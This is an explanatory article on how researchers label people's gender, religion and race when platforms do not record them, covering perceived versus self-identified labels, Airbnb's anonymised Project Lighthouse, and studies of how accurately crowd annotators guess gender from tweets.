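# Labelling gender, religion and other personal attributes that platforms do not record or release

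## Why is there often no recorded answer to check a label against?

Demographic labelling means assigning people to categories such as woman, Muslim or Hispanic without a record of their own answer. Researchers do it to study who uses a service and how the service treats them, auditors to test for discrimination, and companies to sell advertising. The records are missing in large part because these categories are sensitive attributes, which are personal characteristics whose disclosure or misuse can harm the person.

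Suppose a researcher has 10,000 public profiles from a social network, with a count of how often the network displayed each person's posts, and wants to know whether it shows women's posts less often than men's. The researcher could compare the average count for each group, but the profiles contain only a name, a photograph and a short biography, with no field for gender. So the researcher has people or software label each profile "woman" or "man". Some of the labels will be wrong. To find out how many, the researcher would need the ground truth, meaning the answers that determine whether each label counts as correct. But the researcher needed labels because the ground truth was not available for all 10,000 people.

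### Not asked, not released, or only inferred

A gender column may be empty because the platform never asked users for their gender, asked but did not release their answers, or has only its own guess. How feasible it is to check a label depends on which of these is true.

Twitter, now called X, is the best-known platform that did not ask. Underwood (2012), a product manager there, wrote in *Gender targeting for Promoted Products* that "we don't ask people to share their gender on Twitter", so only the users knew the answer. Twitter was researchers' favourite source, but Tonglet, Jehoul and colleagues point out in *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users with Programmatic Weak Supervision* that its Academic Research API, an interface for downloading posts and profiles in bulk, supplied no demographics. Anyone who wanted to generalise from Twitter to a whole population had to predict them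 first. Twitter did have a field for location, but most users left it blank. The list of user fields that X now publishes for developers still has no entry for gender or religion.

Facebook's sign-up form asks for the user's gender, according to *Creating a Facebook account*, a guide from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. But Meta's *Data dictionary*, which lists the fields in the archive of public posts that the company opens to approved researchers, has no gender or religion field for Facebook profiles. It does include a country for each profile's owner, as predicted by Meta.

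Facebook profiles once had a field for religion, and apps could request its contents. In April 2018 Facebook (2018) announced that apps could no longer ask for religious or political views. Requests for those fields would come back empty, just as they did for users who had left them blank, according to Archibong (2018), in *API and Other Platform Product Changes*. An app could therefore no longer tell a withheld answer from a blank one. The same update ended developers' access to aggregated, anonymised figures on the age and gender of their apps' users, so even a group's overall share became harder to learn. On 1 December 2022 Facebook removed the religious-views field from profiles, a change that Fox Business' *Facebook to remove religious and political views, 'interested in' information from profiles* (2022) had reported two weeks earlier. Meta could still compare an outsider's gender labels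 with its users' answers, which nobody could do at Twitter.

Twitter nevertheless sold advertising by gender. From October 2012 it inferred gender from public signals such as profile names and the accounts a person followed, and it left users unlabelled where the signals were weak. Underwood put the accuracy at "more than 90 percent", based on a panel of human testers, so the figure measures how often the program's guesses matched other people's impressions of users. BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Has Been Guessing Your Gender And People Are Pissed* reported that new settings in 2017 showed users what Twitter had assumed about them and let them change it. After that, Twitter's gender data could contain both guesses and users' corrections.

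Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, asked 109 Twitter users to look up the gender that Twitter had on file for them. It was wrong for 21, or 19%. Sixteen of the 109 said they had told Twitter their gender at some point; without them, the error rate is 20 in 93, or about 22%. Neither figure is a good estimate for Twitter as a whole, because the survey ran for only four days, spread through Twitter and drew a disproportionate number of gay and bisexual users, and 61% of respondents did not know whether they had ever given Twitter their gender. The survey does show that an inferred gender in a company's database is another label that can be wrong, although an auditor who obtained the data could easily mistake it for a record.

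Privacy is one reason platforms withhold such data. Archibong cites it, along with security, for Facebook's 2018 restrictions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) lists blackmail and threats among the possible consequences of re-identifying people in a dataset. The danger is even greater for members of a persecuted religion.

Data-protection rules restrict what personal data companies may hold, and in the EU they restrict religion more tightly than gender. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) found that US law requires some companies in employment, credit and health care to collect sensitive attributes and forbids others from doing so, and that many companies with a choice hesitate to collect them. Practitioners interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) worried that inferring missing attributes would violate users' privacy and dignity,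 above all for race or sexual orientation.

Commercial motives are harder to document, since companies seldom announce them. Underwood wanted to keep the Twitter profile simple. Engadget's *Facebook will remove political and religious views from profiles on December 1st* (2022) reports Meta's stated reason for removing religion, which was to make Facebook "easier to navigate and use". Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that advertising can still work when many people are misclassified. A platform that wants gender only for targeting therefore has little reason to spend money on getting it right. A company that records its users' gender or religion also creates evidence that others could use to show that it treats groups differently. No announcement mentions this risk, but legal departments probably consider it.

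### What a label can mean

So far "the answer" has meant what people would say about themselves, but a label can also record other things. For example, an invented user called Andrea was born in Italy, where Andrea is a man's name, and now lives in Chicago. Andrea is non-binary and would say so if asked, so "non-binary" is the self-identified label, the category a person gives for themselves. A crowd worker sees a beard in the profile photo and marks Andrea as a man. This is a perceived label, the category an observer assigns after seeing a name, photo, text or profile. A program looks up the first name in a US list, where most Andreas are women, and returns "woman". This is a proxy label, a category computed from correlated data such as a first name or an address.

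Each procedure works as intended, and which one is in error depends on the question. If readers scroll past posts by people they take to be women, the perceived label is closest to what causes their behaviour. Airbnb, the lodging site, uses perceived race for a similar reason when it looks for discrimination among its users. If the question is whether people who call themselves women reach fewer readers, a perceived label is only a stand-in for how those people describe themselves.

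Gender is hard to observe because part of it is internal. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues define it as a person's "internal, deeply held sense of their gender", which is also tied to social, cultural and legal factors. They distinguish it from sex, which others assign at birth on medical grounds. A photograph shows how someone presented on one day. Some people transition after the photo, sometimes years later, and some who have not told their families or employers about their gender avoid revealing it online.

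Religion is even harder to check, because the word covers belief, practice and community background, which need not go together. A man from a Muslim family might stop believing at twenty but still fast with his parents in Ramadan. He might tick "Muslim" on a form that asks for his community and "none" on a survey about belief. His surname is evidence of his family background, and a photo from an Eid dinner is evidence that he practises to some degree, or at least spends time with people who do. An annotator (a person or model that assigns labels to records) can't tell from either what he believes. People also convert, or drift away without telling anyone. Those who face hostility have the strongest reasons to hide what they believe, so annotators will tend to miss them, and these errors do not average out as the dataset grows.

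### Where labels come from in practice

Fabris and colleagues made the broadest inventory of how researchers obtain sensitive attributes. They collected 558 conference and workshop articles from between 2014 and June 2021 on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated systems treat groups equitably. They then documented the 226 datasets the articles used. Labelling methods varied widely across these datasets.

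| Source of the label | Example from the survey by Fabris and colleagues | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| The person, at registration or in a survey | MovieLens, a set of film ratings; Adult, drawn from a 1994 US population survey | Self-identified category, chosen from fixed options |
| An expert | Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, where a surgical dermatologist graded politicians' skin type from photos | Perceived category |
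| Crowd workers or a labelling firm | Occupations in Google Images; CelebA, a set of celebrity photos | Perceived category |
| A classifier | Racial Faces in the Wild, labelled with the commercial face-analysis service Face++ | Proxy computed from a photo |
| Rules applied to text | Bias in Bios, which uses gendered words such as "she" | Proxy computed from wording |
| A knowledge base | RtGender, which draws on Wikipedia | Whatever the editors had entered |

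Even the top row has limits. Fabris and colleagues found no dataset in which people had described themselves in their own words, and Microsoft's Bing offered only two genders at registration, so a study of its users misclassified or left out everyone else. In the lower rows, assigning a sensitive attribute is classification, so one would expect its accuracy to be reported with the data, but Fabris and colleagues found that it rarely is. Some datasets don't contain the attribute at all. German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s, was the third most popular dataset in the survey, with 35 articles, and many researchers ran experiments on it with sex as the sensitive attribute. A 2019 re-examination of its coding showed that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from the file, but experiments that treated sex as known kept appearing afterwards.

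Social media research has more sources of labels. Tonglet and colleagues describe studies that compare user names with dictionaries of male and female names, match accounts to voter registration records, or recruit a panel of users who disclose their attributes for the research. A panel comes closest to ground truth, but it is slow to enlarge, and people who volunteer may behave differently online from those who don't. Language models are a newer source, and the survey of fairness datasets predates their use. A researcher can give a model a biography and ask for the author's likely gender or religion. The model then stands in for an observer, so its output is best treated as a perceived label, even though no person made the judgement.

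These methods were already common a decade ago. Cesare, Grant and Nsoesie (2017), in *Detection of User Demographics on Social Media*, reviewed 60 studies from 2006 to 2016 that inferred users' demographics. Of these, 39 used Twitter and 47 predicted gender, nearly always as one of two options. Their search terms covered age, race, ethnicity and gender, so the review doesn't show how common work on religion was. They named the lack of ground truth as a major limitation. They noted that researchers who matched names against outside lists could not reliably assess their accuracy, and that those who trained classifiers often took their "true" labels from name matching or human annotators. More recently, Tonglet and colleagues set out to avoid hand-labelling but still tested their method against a hand-labelled set and called those labels ground truth.

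### The basic measures

If 4,000 of the users behind the 10,000 profiles are known to be women, the base rate, which is the true share of a population that belongs to a group, is 40%. An annotator labels 3,500 profiles as women's, and 2,800 of those labels are right. Precision is the share of people given a label who belong to the group, here 2,800 out of 3,500, or 80%. Recall is the share of the group who are given the label, here 2,800 out of 4,000, or 70%. The group labelled as women therefore includes 700 people who are not women and omits 1,200 women.

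When the base rate is low, precision can be low even if the annotator seems good. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 users belong to a religious minority, a base rate of 2%. An annotator correctly labels 180 of them but wrongly gives the same label to 490 of the other 9,800 users, or 5%. Recall is 90%, and about 95% of all labels are correct. But precision is only 27% (180 out of 670), so nearly three in four people given the label do not belong to the minority. An annotator who labelled nobody as a member would be 98% accurate. A single accuracy figure like the one Twitter published is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

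Calculating precision and recall requires the true labels for at least a sample. Researchers can measure inter-annotator agreement without them, which helps to explain its popularity. It is a measure of how often annotators give the same label, usually reported as a coefficient such as Fleiss' κ (kappa) or Krippendorff's α (alpha), which corrects for agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means that the annotators always agreed, and a score near 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Low agreement is a sign of errors, since two annotators who give one person different labels cannot both be right. High agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because annotators can make the same mistake. For example, five crowd workers shown Andrea's beard would probably all answer "man", and they could all be wrong.

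## When is the right label what other people perceive?

In a study of discrimination, the right label can be the one a stranger would give. The five crowd workers who call Andrea a man are wrong about Andrea's gender, but they may be right about how Andrea looks to a stranger. Airbnb tells its users that it studies how others see them because discrimination depends on perception, "regardless of whether that perception is accurate".

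The choice of label can change the result even if the researcher makes no mistake. Suppose 1,000 guests ask to book rooms, and 200 of them describe themselves as Black. Hosts perceive 150 of those 200 as Black, along with 10 guests who describe themselves differently. They accept 80% of the guests they perceive as Black and 90% of everyone else. A researcher who knows what the hosts perceived finds a gap of 10 percentage points. A researcher who has only the guests' own answers finds a gap of 7.4 points, because hosts accepted 50 of the Black guests at the higher rate and 10 of the other guests at the lower rate. The first figure measures how hosts respond to what they see, and the second measures how much worse Black guests fare. A study of identity or belief, such as a survey of how many users are Muslim, still needs self-identified labels.

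### How Project Lighthouse works

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse is the best-documented attempt by a company to measure discrimination using labels of perceived race. By 2016, guests were using the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe being turned away. The case study *Project Lighthouse* reports that the company tightened its rules but struggled to tell whether they were working because it did not ask users for their race. Airbnb launched the project in the United States in June 2020, after two years of development with advice from civil rights and privacy groups.

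*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed to compare how often hosts accept guests perceived as white and guests perceived as Black, without creating a list of users' races that an employee or a hacker could use to target people.

Airbnb first counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. These counts can identify someone even without a name. If only one guest has 11 acceptances and one rejection, anyone with access to the company's booking records can find that guest's row. A program therefore makes the data k-anonymous, meaning that at least k rows share each combination of values. It groups rows with similar counts, averages the counts within each group, and deletes rows too unusual to fit into one.

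The program then gives each remaining guest a random number. It writes a separate file with the random number, the guest's first name and a link to the profile photo, and encrypts the file so that only an outside research partner can open it. Airbnb keeps no record of which account received which number. A human labeller at the partner looks at each name and photo and chooses a race for the most prominent person in the picture. The partner sends back a file with only the random number, the label, a code for the labeller and the number of people in the photo. Airbnb uses the random numbers to attach the labels to the booking counts, then deletes the numbers.

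Under k-anonymity, everyone in a group may have the same label, so anyone who can work out which group a guest is in also learns the guest's label. A stricter standard, p-sensitive k-anonymity, also requires at least p different labels in every group. Where a group has only one label, Airbnb's program picks a row at random and changes its label. The table follows a toy example by Basu and colleagues in which both k and p are 2.

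| Guest | Accepted / rejected | Stored counts | Partner's label | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1.5 | White | White |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1.5 | White | Black (changed) |
| 3 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | White | White |
| 4 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 11 / 1 | Deleted | None | None |

Airbnb's final dataset contains only the stored counts and labels. Someone who knows guest 1's booking history can narrow the search to two rows, one labelled white and one labelled Black, but cannot tell which is guest 1's.

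Basu and colleagues designed the system to prevent a snooper from being certain of a label, but the snooper can still guess well. In a group of five with four white labels, for example, a guess of "white" will usually be right. The partner's staff also see faces and first names, which they could match to photos elsewhere online. Basu and colleagues rated this attack as highly likely and were working on ways to obscure faces.

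### What anonymisation costs

Anonymisation can hide the gap the data are meant to reveal. In the toy example, hosts accepted 50% of requests from the three guests whom the partner labelled white and 67% of requests from the one labelled Black. After the program changes guest 2's label, both rates are 55%.

Far fewer labels change in realistic data, because many guests share the same small counts, which makes the groups large. In most of Basu and colleagues' simulations, less than 1% of rows were in a group with only one label when k was 5 or more. They simulated experiments with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests in which a new feature narrowed the acceptance gap by a known amount, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. With k at 5 or 10, the smallest change the analysis could detect 80% of the time grew by up to a quarter of a percentage point, or 20%.

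Anonymisation also shrank the estimates. When the feature truly narrowed the gap by 1 point and the experiment covered 400,000 requests, the average estimate was 0.97 points at k = 5 and 0.89 at k = 100. Basu and colleagues chose k = 5 and p = 2, and proposed running experiments for longer to make up for the lost sensitivity. Longer experiments would not correct the shrinkage, which hardly varied with sample size in their results. The simulations also assigned each guest to a group directly, without anyone judging a photo, so they measure only the effect of anonymisation, and labelling errors would add to it.

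Airbnb has since replaced these custom simulations with a general test of whether anonymised data are still good enough. Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse*, anonymising synthetic versions of the Adult census dataset about 400,000 times and checking each time whether the differences between racial groups remained statistically significant and in the same direction. When the data met Airbnb's quality thresholds, 95.7% of checks had the same result before and after anonymisation. Real differences disappeared in 2.8% of checks, and false ones appeared in 1.5%. When the data missed a threshold, only 74.3% of checks had the same result.

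Deleting the rows of guests with unusual histories is also a concern, because those guests may not be a random selection. In *Core Mondrian*, Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025) present a newer anonymisation program that typically keeps 98% to 99% of records in Lighthouse analyses. They warn that careless deletion can bias results for underrepresented groups. If 2% of all rows are deleted but most of them belong to one small group, the overall figure will look reassuring even though that group's result is badly wrong.

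### The booking results

Airbnb published the first results in December 2022. It measured the booking success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation, in a random sample of 750,000 booking attempts from 2021. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) added figures for 2023.

| Perceived race of guest | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian; Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% each | 95.7–95.8% |
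| Other/unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The 2022 release gives a 2021 figure of 94.4% for Latino/Hispanic guests. This is probably a misprint, because the 2024 update gives 93.4%, as does *Your ability to successfully book an Airbnb...* (Bove, 2022), a news report from the week of the 2022 release. No later figures seem to exist, since the project's page on Airbnb's website, *2024 update* (Airbnb, 2024), still presented the 2024 report as the latest in September 2026.

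In 2021, 8.6% of booking attempts by guests perceived as Black failed, against 5.9% for guests perceived as white. In 2023 the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%. The gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4, which Airbnb describes as nearly cut in half. The relative difference shrank less, with attempts by guests perceived as Black failing 46% more often in 2021 and 37% more often in 2023. Most of the narrowing in percentage points came from failures becoming rarer for both groups.

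The gap in success rates also understates how differently hosts treat the two groups, because most reservations go through Instant Book, which confirms a booking without asking the host. If 60% of attempts in each group had used Instant Book in 2021 and all of those had succeeded, the overall gap of 2.7 points would have come entirely from the other 40%. Among those attempts, which needed a host's approval, the gap would have been 6.8 points. The 60% is an assumption, because Airbnb has published only that Instant Book accounts for most reservations.

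Nobody can tell from these figures which change narrowed the gap. Airbnb made it easier to qualify for Instant Book and made pending requests more prominent so that hosts would leave fewer unanswered. In its update, Airbnb credits both, along with other changes it does not list. Success rates rose for every group, as expected from changes that help everyone. The mix of guests and hosts could also have shifted between 2021, when the pandemic still disrupted travel, and 2023. To separate the causes, Airbnb would have to give each change to a random selection of users and compare the gaps. Lighthouse can be used for such experiments, and Basu and colleagues designed their simulations around them, but the published update only compares two years.

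In October 2018, Airbnb announced that hosts would no longer see a guest's photo until they had accepted the booking (Airbnb, 2020). Airbnb separately estimated in its 2022 release that this change narrowed the Black–white gap by less than half a percentage point, or roughly a fifth of the gap at the time.

### Whose perception do the labels record?

The photo change weakens the argument that Lighthouse measures what hosts perceive. The partner's labellers see a guest's first name and photo, but since the change, a host deciding on a request sees the name but not the photo. If a guest called Jordan has a photo showing a Black man, the labeller will probably mark him as Black, while the host may have no idea of his race. Entrepreneur reported that Airbnb was testing a version in Oregon that showed hosts only a guest's initials until they confirmed the booking, which would widen the difference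 between what labellers and hosts see.

So the labels now record how guests would look to someone who could see them, and a gap between the groups need not come from hosts reacting to race. Some hosts will guess a guest's race from the name. But Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino/Hispanic have fewer reviews, and guests without reviews are less likely to get a booking. A host who never thinks about race but prefers guests with reviews would therefore add to the gap. Basu and colleagues set out to measure the gap whether it results from individual prejudice or wider inequality. For wider inequality, the guests' own answers might be an equally good label, or a better one. But labelling from photos keeps the groups the same when Airbnb changes what hosts can see, and Airbnb needed that to compare the gap before and after it hid the photos.

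The labellers also differ from hosts in that they work in the United States, do not know that the photos come from Airbnb, and have to name a race, whereas a host skimming a request may form no clear impression. Only one labeller judges each guest, so a guest whom half of all hosts would see as Black ends up wholly in one category. Several labellers per guest would give a proportion instead, and Basu and colleagues list "multiple perceivers" among the changes they wanted to test. How often labellers agree with people's own descriptions is a separate question, and it matters less when the aim is to measure hosts' impressions.

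"Other/unknown" is the hardest category to interpret. It includes people whom the labeller places in none of the four named groups, people whose race the labeller cannot guess, and photos that show no person, such as a picture of a dog. Its success rate of 93.2% in 2021 averages over all of these, so a high rejection rate for Native American guests, for example, could go unnoticed. People who expect discrimination may also be more likely to post a landscape instead of their face, or to opt out of the project altogether. Either choice would remove some of the guests the study most needs to include from the labelled groups.

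### Other marketplaces

Outside researchers can use perceived labels without a company's help if profiles are public. In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected about 13,500 profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help for jobs such as moving furniture, and Fiverr, where they buy online services such as graphic design. Crowd workers labelled the gender and race of the person in each profile photo. On both sites, these labels correlated with the freelancers' reviews and ratings. On TaskRabbit, for example, women had fewer reviews than comparable men, and freelancers perceived as Black had lower ratings.

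These labels were closer to what customers saw than Lighthouse's are to what hosts now see, because customers could see the photos when they chose whom to hire. On TaskRabbit, the match is better for hiring than for ratings, because customers have usually met the worker before reviewing them and have much more than a photo to go on. The outcomes are weaker evidence than Airbnb's, because Airbnb knows about every request that a host refused, while the researchers could not see the customers who looked at a profile and moved on. They had to treat a low number of reviews as a sign of fewer jobs. They also could not rule out that workers differed in ways that a profile doesn't show.

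An experiment can avoid this last problem by creating the perception itself. Bove describes a 2015 Harvard study in which researchers used fake accounts to send about 6,400 booking requests to Airbnb hosts. The profiles were identical except for the names, and hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The researchers needed no annotators because they had chosen the names. But the result applies to invented guests with conspicuous names, so it cannot replace Lighthouse's measurement of what happens to real guests.

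LinkedIn combines self-reports from about 6% of its US members with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) instead of using perceived labels, as *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes. BISG estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and place of residence. Airbnb had considered BISG, but found it too inaccurate in preliminary research for measuring the acceptance gap. LinkedIn, by contrast, tests AI systems that rank people and content. If a ranking program does not use candidates' photos, there is no observer whose impression the label should match, and members' own descriptions are a sensible target. The case is less clear if the program learns from the clicks of recruiters, who do see photos.

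### Does the argument extend to religion?

Airbnb's rules also forbid discrimination by religion, although the published Lighthouse results cover only race. The argument for perceived labels applies equally to religion. On 15 September 2001 a gunman in Arizona murdered Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh who wore a turban, in retaliation for the attacks of 11 September. A dataset that recorded only his self-identified religion would correctly classify the murder as violence against a Sikh, but would omit the anti-Muslim hatred that helps to explain it.

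Most people's religion is invisible to a stranger. A headscarf, turban or skullcap may reveal it, as may a name such as Muhammad, but a typical profile has no such sign. A host looking at one will probably not think about religion, but an annotator asked for the guest's religion has to, and may write "Christian" for anyone white. Researchers studying religious discrimination should therefore let annotators answer "no impression" and expect that to be the most common answer. The results will apply to people who are visibly or audibly religious and to those whom others mistake for them, but hardly to believers whom nobody recognises.

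Observers also confuse religion with ethnicity. If hosts reject guests called Muhammad, they may dislike Muslims, Arabs, immigrants or all three, and we cannot tell which by labelling the guests as perceived Muslims. An experiment can sometimes separate these motives. For *Identifying barriers to Muslim integration in France* (2010), Adida, Laitin and Valfort sent employers applications from two fictional French women with the same Senegalese surname, Diouf. One was called Marie and had worked for a Catholic charity, and the other was called Khadija and had worked for a Muslim one. Employers were about two and a half times as likely to invite Marie to an interview as Khadija, and the women's shared ethnic origin cannot explain the difference.

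Lighthouse's privacy method would also work less well for a small religious minority. Basu and colleagues mention the criticism that p-sensitivity can spoil data in which some labels are rare. Suppose labellers perceive 200 of 10,000 guests as Muslim, and the program sorts the guests at random into 2,000 groups of five. About 1,800 groups will contain nobody with that label, so the program will have to change one label in each. The stored data would label about 2,000 guests as Muslim, nine in ten of them falsely. Larger groups would reduce the damage, but even with 100 guests in each, about one group in eight would need a false label.

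## How often do human annotators get it right?

A stranger's impression is the right label for studying discrimination, but researchers studying how people describe themselves need to know how often that impression is correct. Measuring this requires both the annotators' labels and the people's own answers, and few studies have both. *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) is one that does.

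### Guessing gender from tweets

The experiment covered 2,607 Twitter users who had stated their gender on another public profile linked to their account. For each user, the researchers drew 100 tweets from a six-month period and removed web addresses and mentions of other accounts. Nine crowd workers in the United States judged each user from 20 of these tweets alone. They had to choose "male" or "female", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and earned two cents per guess. To catch people who clicked at random, the researchers mixed in tasks where one of the first tweets revealed the answer, and banned anyone who failed two of them.

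Single guesses were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority of the nine guesses was right for 85.8% of users. The table shows each outcome of the majority vote as a share of all users.

| User's own answer | Majority guessed male | Majority guessed female |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 40.1% | 7.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 45.8% |

The crowd correctly labelled 88% of the women and just under 84% of the men. Because the sample had about as many men as women, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, and the crowd put the share of women at 53.7%, when the true share was 51.9%. On a forum where only 10% of users were women, a crowd with the same error rates would label about 24% of users as women, and more than six in ten of those labels would be wrong.

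The workers saw only text, and an annotator who also has a name and a photo would probably do better. Flekova and colleagues found that the workers relied on stereotypes that were mostly accurate, but sometimes exaggerated them. They overestimated how much men write about sport and business and how much women express joy. Most readers will therefore mistake a woman who tweets mainly about football for a man.

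### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two workers judging the same user agreed 70% of the time. With two options that are about equally common, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The published Fleiss' kappa is 0.396. The calculation does not include the users' real gender, so workers who all followed the same false stereotype would score a perfect 1.

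With the self-reports, we can work out how often both workers in a pair were wrong. When two workers disagree over a two-way choice, exactly one is right, so the 30% of pairs who disagreed account for 15 points of the 75.7% accuracy. The other 60.7 points must come from pairs in which both workers were right, which leaves 9.3% of pairs in which both were wrong.

| Two workers judging the same user | Derived from the results | If their errors were independent |
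|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| One right, one wrong | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| Both wrong | 9.3% | 5.9% |

When two annotators agreed on a label, they were wrong about 13% of the time. A researcher who kept only the users they agreed on would discard 30% of the data and still have that error rate in the rest.

Majority votes run into the same problem. If nine workers were each right 75.7% of the time and their errors were independent, the chance of at least five being right would be the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

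C(9, k) × 0.757^k × 0.243^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k workers out of nine. The sum is 0.956. Nine independent workers would thus have reached about 95.6%, with 4.4% of users mislabelled. The real workers mislabelled 14.2%, about three times as many. Three independent workers would have reached 85.2%, so the nine real votes were worth little more than three independent ones.

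The calculation fails because it treats every user as equally hard to judge. Voting corrects a worker who misreads a tweet or clicks too fast, but it can't help with a user whose tweets mislead most readers. Flekova and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply from one vote to three, less from three to five, and barely changed from five to nine. If errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen another five points between five votes and nine. Workers also tended to take older users for younger than they were, so averaging nine guesses about age cut the typical error only from 7.3 years to 6.1.

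### Users whom most people misread

An earlier Dutch experiment collected far more votes per user. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014), visitors to a website played a game guessing the sex and age of 200 Twitter users after seeing 20 to 40 tweets from each. Between May and August 2013 they made about 42,000 usable guesses, or about 210 per user. People who made at least seven guesses were right about sex 71% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of 210 such players would almost never be wrong, but the actual majority was wrong about 32 of the 200 users (16 men and 16 women), an accuracy of 84%.

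Players did not improve during the game, even though it showed them the correct answer after every guess. Many of their mistakes were reasonable readings of the tweets. For example, 77% of 181 players thought a 16-year-old boy who wrote "lalaloveya" followed by a heart was a girl. He mostly talked to female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style. Nguyen and colleagues argue that people express gender through language in different ways and to different degrees, so a program or person with only the text may be unable to do much better. They estimate that between 10.5% and 16% of the users did not write in the way the crowd associated with their sex. The higher figure includes every user whom most players got wrong, and the lower one includes only the 21 whom a text classifier also got wrong.

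Even so, not all of the 32 wrote like the other sex. A 40-year-old woman who tweeted about falling over and about the Dutch cabinet counts as an error because only 46% of 200 players thought she was female. A majority label doesn't show that the players were almost evenly split. Recording the proportion of votes would distinguish her from the boy, whose sex most players guessed wrong.

The correct answers in the game came from annotators rather than from the users themselves. The annotators assigned each user's sex after reading the tweets, the Twitter profile and any accounts they could find on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. The 84% therefore measures how often a crowd that saw a few tweets agreed with annotators who had seen much more. If a user's online presence misled the annotators, a player who guessed correctly would have been marked wrong. Flekova and colleagues used self-reports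 and got nearly the same result, so wrong reference labels are less likely to explain most of the errors in the Dutch game.

### When annotators cannot tell

Both experiments forced a choice between two answers, so a worker who had no idea still had to produce a label, which looks the same in the finished data as a confident one. Workers had some sense of when they were guessing. In the American experiment, their average confidence was 3.47 for correct guesses and 2.84 for wrong ones. An "unclear" option would therefore probably remove more bad labels than good ones, though it would also leave some users unlabelled. It would not remove most of the errors, because 2.84 is close to the middle of the scale, and people who are moderately sure of themselves will usually answer. Accuracy also hardly changed with confidence among users whose average confidence rating was between 1 and 3.

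Annotators may tend to label people as male when a photo gives little indication of gender. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined COCO and OpenImages, two large photo collections used to train image-recognition software. They treated a person's gender as unlikely to be identifiable if the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or if face-detection software found no face. In COCO, 77% of the images with such people had a male label. In a random subset of 100,000 OpenImages photos, the figure was 69%.

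Annotators seem to have inferred the gender of these hard-to-identify people from the setting. Male labels were 4.5 times as common as female ones in scenes of outdoor transport and 2.9 times as common on sports fields and in parks, but only 1.2 times as common in shops and restaurants. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators treat "male" as the default.

These percentages aren't error rates, since nobody knows the gender of the people in the photos. There may have been more men than women on the sports fields. The test for "unlikely to be identifiable" is also rough, because someone facing away from the camera has no detectable face but may have visible hair and clothes. Still, an annotator who labels a distant figure based on the surroundings is recording who they expect to find there. A researcher who used these labels to study how often women appear in sports photos would partly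 be measuring the annotators' expectations.

Giving annotators a neutral answer does not help if a later step discards it. The people who described the COCO photos wrote captions, in which they could use "person", and were not asked to record gender. Other researchers later used the captions to label an image male if at least one contained "man" and none mentioned "woman". Under this rule, if four people write "person" and a fifth writes "man", the image is labelled male. Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators clearer instructions and removing gender labels where gender cannot be determined.

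### Non-binary people

A forced choice between "male" and "female" mislabels every non-binary person, but adding a third option may not help much. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, labelled 5,670 computer science professors at US universities to study who collaborates with whom. Seven students looked for a photo of each professor and recorded "man", "woman", "non-binary/uncertain" or "no photo found". A program then labelled everyone whose name was strongly associated with one gender, and the students' labels were used only for the rest.

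The researchers also surveyed the professors, and 811 gave their gender. The combined procedure matched 794 of these answers, or 98%. The 17 people it got wrong were two men for whom the students had found no photo and all 15 professors who had described themselves as non-binary.

The order of the steps was part of the problem. The name program could return only "man" or "woman", and because it ran first, its label took precedence over the students'. The students themselves had put only 3 of the 15 in the "non-binary/uncertain" category, a recall of 20%. Yet when a second student relabelled 283 randomly chosen professors, the gender labels matched in 282 cases and the race labels in 251.

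The procedure could score 98% despite this failure because non-binary professors made up less than 2% of those who answered. A procedure that recognised every man and every woman but no one else would have scored 98.2%. The 98% is also slightly inflated, because Barnes and colleagues chose the program's confidence thresholds to best match the same survey answers. In the full set of 5,670, they report 13 non-binary scholars in the text and 8 in a table. Both numbers are too low, because at least 15 scholars in the set are non-binary and the procedure labelled none of them as such.

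Students ticked the same third option whether they took someone for non-binary or couldn't decide between "man" and "woman". Separate boxes would let researchers leave out the uncertain cases without leaving out people perceived as non-binary. They would not have helped with the 12 professors whom the students either took for men or women or had found no photo of.

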